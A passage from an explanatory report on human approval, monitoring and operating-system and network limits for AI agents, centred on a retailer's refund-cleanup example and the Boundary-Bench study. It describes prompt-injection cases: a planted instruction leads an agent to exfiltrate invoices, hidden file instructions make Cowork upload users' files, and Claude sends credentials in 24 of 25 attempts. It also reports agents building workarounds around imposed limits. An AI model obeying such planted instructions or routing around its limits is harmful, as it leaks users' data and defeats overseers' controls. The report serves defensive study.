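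A plan made at the start won't cover later steps that depend on what the agent finds. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for placing checkpoints during longer tasks. Frequent checks take up the user's time, but infrequent ones let an early error spoil more of the later work, so the model calculates the spacing that minimises the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The method assumes that the agent can redo faulty work, so it suits drafting a report better than emailing customers.

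### Showing consequences instead of commands

An approval prompt can be accurate and still leave out information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

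Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review such requests, half of them unsafe, with four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
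| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence also seemed to help, but with only 20 people per group, the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

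Good prompts also take time to read. At 33 seconds each, forty decisions would take Dana 22 minutes. Where software can detect a violation itself, it should block the action without involving her. When the researchers used their monitor this way with one agent, runs with an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100.

*Shall We Approve?* applies the same idea to commands and calls it consequence-aware approval. During the trial run, its monitor, Caper, traces the command's requests to the operating system but passes only the important effects to the model that decides. This reduces a typical record from 62.5 to 0.9 kilobytes.

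In one test, a user asked for a routine database migration, but the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model refused. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

Wu and colleagues also tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil a request causes harm. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The improvement was much smaller than in the earlier test of harm hidden inside tools, the problem Caper was designed for.

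A command's effects have to be reviewed before they become final. Another system, YoloFS, shows the agent what a command changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. In the hidden-harm test, 35.3% of its runs ended in harm, mostly because the agent never undid anything. On SABER it did slightly worse than no approval, because a password can't be recalled once it has been sent.

Caper's approver is a model, so these results don't show how well people would use the reports. But a 0.9-kilobyte report is only about 150 words, which is short enough for Dana to read. She would learn far more from "This script will delete 43 refunds, including three from September" than from the script's name.

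### Saving prompts for actions that are hard to undo

Asking Dana only about actions she couldn't reverse would also spare her attention. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from those that only read data to those that can't be undone, such as sending information to outsiders. It sets three conditions for complete reversal: the full earlier state was saved, the agent's side can restore it without outside help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A deleted refund fails the last condition if the customer has already received an automatic notice about it.

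The system did not reduce the number of approval prompts. In a replay of 1,209 recorded harmless runs, it would have prompted users 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before any change. The system covered all 29 attacks, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

This is probably because few actions are easy to undo. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 real tools, and 172 of the 203 that change something fall into classes that require a prompt. These labels are drafts, and a reviewer's ratings matched only 75 of the 148 labels sampled. A company that wants fewer prompts therefore has to make more actions reversible. The retailer could hide deleted refunds for 48 hours before removing them, much as Railway now delays deletions. It should restore individual refunds rather than the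 whole table, because restoring an old copy of the table would erase any refunds that staff had entered since.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends more evidence and more independent review before running actions that remain irreversible. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, despite its testers' results. This makes sense if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system, a situation the experiment did not test.

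### When approval only assigns blame

Approval protects the retailer when Dana has information that the software lacks, can see what she is deciding, and is free to refuse. She knows whether the job included September, and she can judge the jackets if she sees that the order contained two. But if the prompt reads only "Delete refund 4418?", she has no basis for an answer, and clicking "allow" only adds her name to the log.

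*Intelligent AI Delegation* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements that put people without real control into a chain of decisions merely to absorb liability. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that records of human review can make a decision look legitimate even if the reviewer never controlled it. Reviewers may not notice that they lack control. Participants in Yan's study felt similarly in control under all three methods, although those who wrote rules let through much more overreach. Under model review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to users, who still approved 46% of them.

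Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation weakens the skills needed to supervise it. If Dana's agent handles refunds for a year, she may forget how to recognize a real duplicate. Mitchell et al. recommend breaks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving. Dana gains from a quick clean-up, so she should confirm what she wanted done, while someone in finance checks that the refunds are duplicates.

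Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. The retailer could add five legitimate refunds to the list of forty and make sure the system never deletes them. It would have to do this sparingly, since these tests are a form of workplace surveillance and staff may learn to look only for the planted errors. If finance approves all 45, the retailer shouldn't count that approval as a safeguard, or blame whoever gave it when the agent deletes the wrong refund.

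## Limits set by the operating system and network, and what they cost

If Dana and finance both approve a bad action, the machine that runs the agent can still limit the damage. Suppose the agent writes a script to total October's refunds and runs it on one of the retailer's servers. The retailer can restrict that script without knowing its purpose:

1. The agent runs under an unprivileged account, which has no administrator rights. Every program it starts inherits that account.
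2. The operating system makes the file system read-only, except for a small work area.
3. A firewall blocks all network traffic except through a proxy, a program that compares each destination with a list and refuses any that isn't on it. The proxy runs under another account, so the agent can't reconfigure it.

| Limit | What it prevents in Dana's case | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged account | The agent changes the server's settings or the nightly refund report's files | Harm within the account's own rights, such as deleting Dana's spreadsheets from the work area |
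| Read-only file system | A faulty script overwrites programs or backups on the server | Snooping, because the script can still read any file that its account can |
| List of permitted destinations | The agent sends the customer file to a stranger's server | A harmful query to a permitted database |

The harmful query matters most here. The agent can't work without the refund database, so the retailer has to put it on the proxy's list of allowed addresses. A query that totals October's refunds and a command that deletes them all go to the same address, so the proxy treats them alike. Only the database's own permissions can allow the first and block the second. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a company can use an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can write to a live system.

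A list of permitted destinations also doesn't restrict what the agent sends to them. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, has to reach Anthropic's service to function. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the uploads because the destination was on the list. Anthropic has fixed this flaw and now thinks of each permitted domain as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits everything the agent can do there.

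Limits that don't depend on intent still work when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine set-up but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking the action against the user's request would not have caught this, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network destinations work in this situation. Like any control, these limits apply only to actions that pass through them.

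### How isolation and access control divide the work

Researchers call such limits isolation. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, distinguishes isolation from access control. Isolation limits how far the damage from an action can spread, whatever caused the action, such as a planted comment or a misread request. Access control determines whether an action is permitted, but not whether the user wants it at that moment. At the retailer, isolation keeps the agent's script away from the rest of the server and access control lets the agent delete refunds only in North, but neither can detect that the second jacket refund isn't a duplicate.

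Isolation is therefore a useful backstop if somebody gets the access policy wrong. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumed the policy was correct and checked only whether the system followed it. Isolation can also be misconfigured, since an administrator can put too many destinations on the network list.

None of the survey's five isolation papers or six access-control papers compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark, so it was unclear which stopped more attacks or how much combining them helped. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) has since begun to test this on a small scale, using a single model. Under strict isolation, the researchers observed no harm from attacks, but agents completed only 6 of 8 legitimate runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. The failed runs were those that had to upload something. When the researchers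 allowed requests to an approved destination, the uploads worked again, but some attacks also sent secrets there.

### What strict limits cost: Boundary-Bench

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured these costs on a larger scale. Their Boundary-Bench, published in August, adds limits to an existing benchmark of 89 tasks that agents do by typing commands, such as building a program or setting up a server. They tested 12 combinations of model and agent software at three levels:

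| Level | Account | File system | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Administrator | Writable | Unrestricted |
| Ordinary account | No administrator rights | No added limits | Unrestricted |
| Strict | No administrator rights, and no way to gain them | Read-only outside a small work area | 205 permitted domains |

Each combination attempted each task three times at each level, for 12 × 89 × 3 × 3 = 9,612 runs. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they discovered them through ordinary error messages.

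Under the strict level, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more. Success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and cost rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. These four combinations include the extremes, with costs for one attempt at all 89 tasks:

| Model and agent software | Tasks completed, open → strict | Cost, open → strict | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | 29.2% |
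| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | 167.3% |

Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. It lowered the average success rate across all 12 combinations from 73.7% to 61.4%, and the remaining limits lowered it only to 59.4%. But an ordinary account already can't write to most system folders, so the read-only file system probably reduced success less than it would have if the researchers had added it first.

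Seven tasks became impossible under the strict level. Six required the agent to write to a protected folder, and one needed a download from a site that wasn't on the list. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of the 82 tasks that remained solvable, and the success rate on these hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%). For the other 32, the researchers had to write new solutions that respected the limits. The success rate on these tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and they cost about 2.6 times as much on average.

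A company can therefore predict much of the disruption these limits will cause. Before giving an agent its regular tasks, the company can apply the planned limits, rerun solutions that worked without them, and see which ones break.

### Retries, timeouts and wrong solutions

Agents rarely gave up when they hit a limit. On the 82 solvable tasks, their runs ended like this:

| Outcome | Open | Strict |
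|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Timeout | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Early stop | 2.4% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions, some of them nearly right. In one task, agents installed a statistics package and usually calculated the right answers, but every run failed because they put the package where other programs couldn't find it.

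Agents often retried blocked connections. Among runs with complete logs, those that hit the network limit recorded 10.5 network refusals on average, and an estimated 62% of such refusals were for a destination already blocked in the same run. Software installers retry automatically, so the agent didn't choose all of these attempts. Agents made no repeated attempts after an error about a read-only file or missing permissions, perhaps because those errors look final.

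Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strict level and read all 200 records. They attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds rather than retries. For example, the model built programming tools from source code because the usual way of installing them was blocked. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Success held at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

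### Choosing a model under restrictions

Grok 4.5 kept the most success but had by far the largest rise in cost. Persistence probably explains both, since an agent that keeps trying other approaches will sometimes find one that works, but every attempt adds cost, even when the task is impossible. Subtracting the published totals shows that Grok 4.5's cost on the seven impossible tasks rose from $1.28 without limits to $47.85 under the strict level, which accounts for about 60% of its added cost. On the 82 solvable tasks, its cost rose by 68% and its success fell by only 2.4 points.

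The loss of success also depends on the agent software. Restrictions roughly doubled Grok 4.5's cost in both Grok Build and Codex, but its success fell only slightly in Grok Build and by 13.9 points in Codex.

A retailer that compared models only in the open environment, without limits, could choose badly. There, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 cost almost the same, at 61 and 63 cents per completed task. Under the strict level, they still complete about the same number of tasks, but Sol costs 89 cents per completed task and Grok 4.5 costs $1.85.

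A more expensive model can be the better choice. Under the strict level, GPT-5.6 Luna costs 32 cents per completed task, but Sol completes about 18 more of the 89 tasks, at roughly $2.40 for each additional one. Sol is worth the extra money if an employee would otherwise have to do those tasks by hand. A spending cap on each task would limit what an agent can waste by persisting at an impossible one, but it would also cut off some workarounds that were about to succeed.

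These comparisons come from one benchmark of computing tasks, with three attempts per task, so small differences between models mean little. Boundary-Bench also measures only how much the limits hinder agents, not how many attacks the limits stop.

### The pressure to loosen limits

When a limit makes an agent fail, the easiest fix is to relax it for every task. Adding Hugging Face to the list of allowed sites would have made the task that needed a missing download possible, because Hugging Face hosts the file. But it would also have let the agents reach that site during the other 88 tasks. If an administrator grants a request like this every week, the list will eventually offer little protection.

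Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, can get in the way of ordinary work. It confines the agent's commands to certain folders and network domains, but most database software can't connect from inside it, even to a permitted address. In its documentation, Anthropic suggests running such commands outside the sandbox with the user's full access, and having the user approve each run. If Dana's agent reached the refund database this way, the sandbox wouldn't limit the most important part of its work.

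CyberArk's survey suggests that bypassing access controls is common, but how often people switch off these limits is unclear. Limits can also save people work. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because most commands inside it don't need approval. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so replacing most of those prompts with a firm boundary seems worthwhile.

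A better response to a failed task may be to set limits for each task separately, as *Sapien* (2026) proposes for general-purpose agents. The single network list in Boundary-Bench was both too broad and too narrow. In the benchmark's own solutions, 36 of the 89 tasks needed the network, and they used 30 domains in total. The strict level permitted 205 domains, but only 9 of those 30. The researchers left out the other 21 on purpose to avoid fitting the list to the tasks. Separate lists could have allowed the missing domains for the tasks that needed them and limited the other 53 tasks to the model's own service.

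Per-task limits could therefore be tighter than one strict setting and still add less overhead, though Boundary-Bench didn't test this. The savings depend on correctly predicting what each task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, the small model that predicted permissions often left out necessary ones. Its omissions were spread almost evenly across twelve of the fifteen permissions, so no simple exception would fix them. If agents build a workaround for each omission, the savings could disappear.

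Applying separate limits takes little computing time. The sandbox in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) starts in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for Docker, a common tool for isolating programs. Starting a new sandbox for each of a thousand commands would take about six seconds instead of five minutes. Limits can also differ between stages of one task. Suppose Dana wants store totals emailed to her managers. One stage could read the refunds and their comments without access to email, then pass only the totals to a second stage that can send them. A planted comment might still corrupt a total, but the second stage would have no customer file to send.

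Claude Code's auto mode sets a still narrower limit by opening sites only for the command that needs them. The agent lists those sites, and the classifier reviews them together with the command before allowing access. If the agent omits a site, the refusal message includes the missing site and the agent can ask again, which takes much less effort than building a workaround. A hijacked agent could list an attacker's site, so this protection depends on the classifier's judgement. According to Anthropic, administrators can instead lock the list of allowed sites so that the agent can't add to it. Dana's original request needs only the model's service and the refund database, so the retailer could lock the list to those two.
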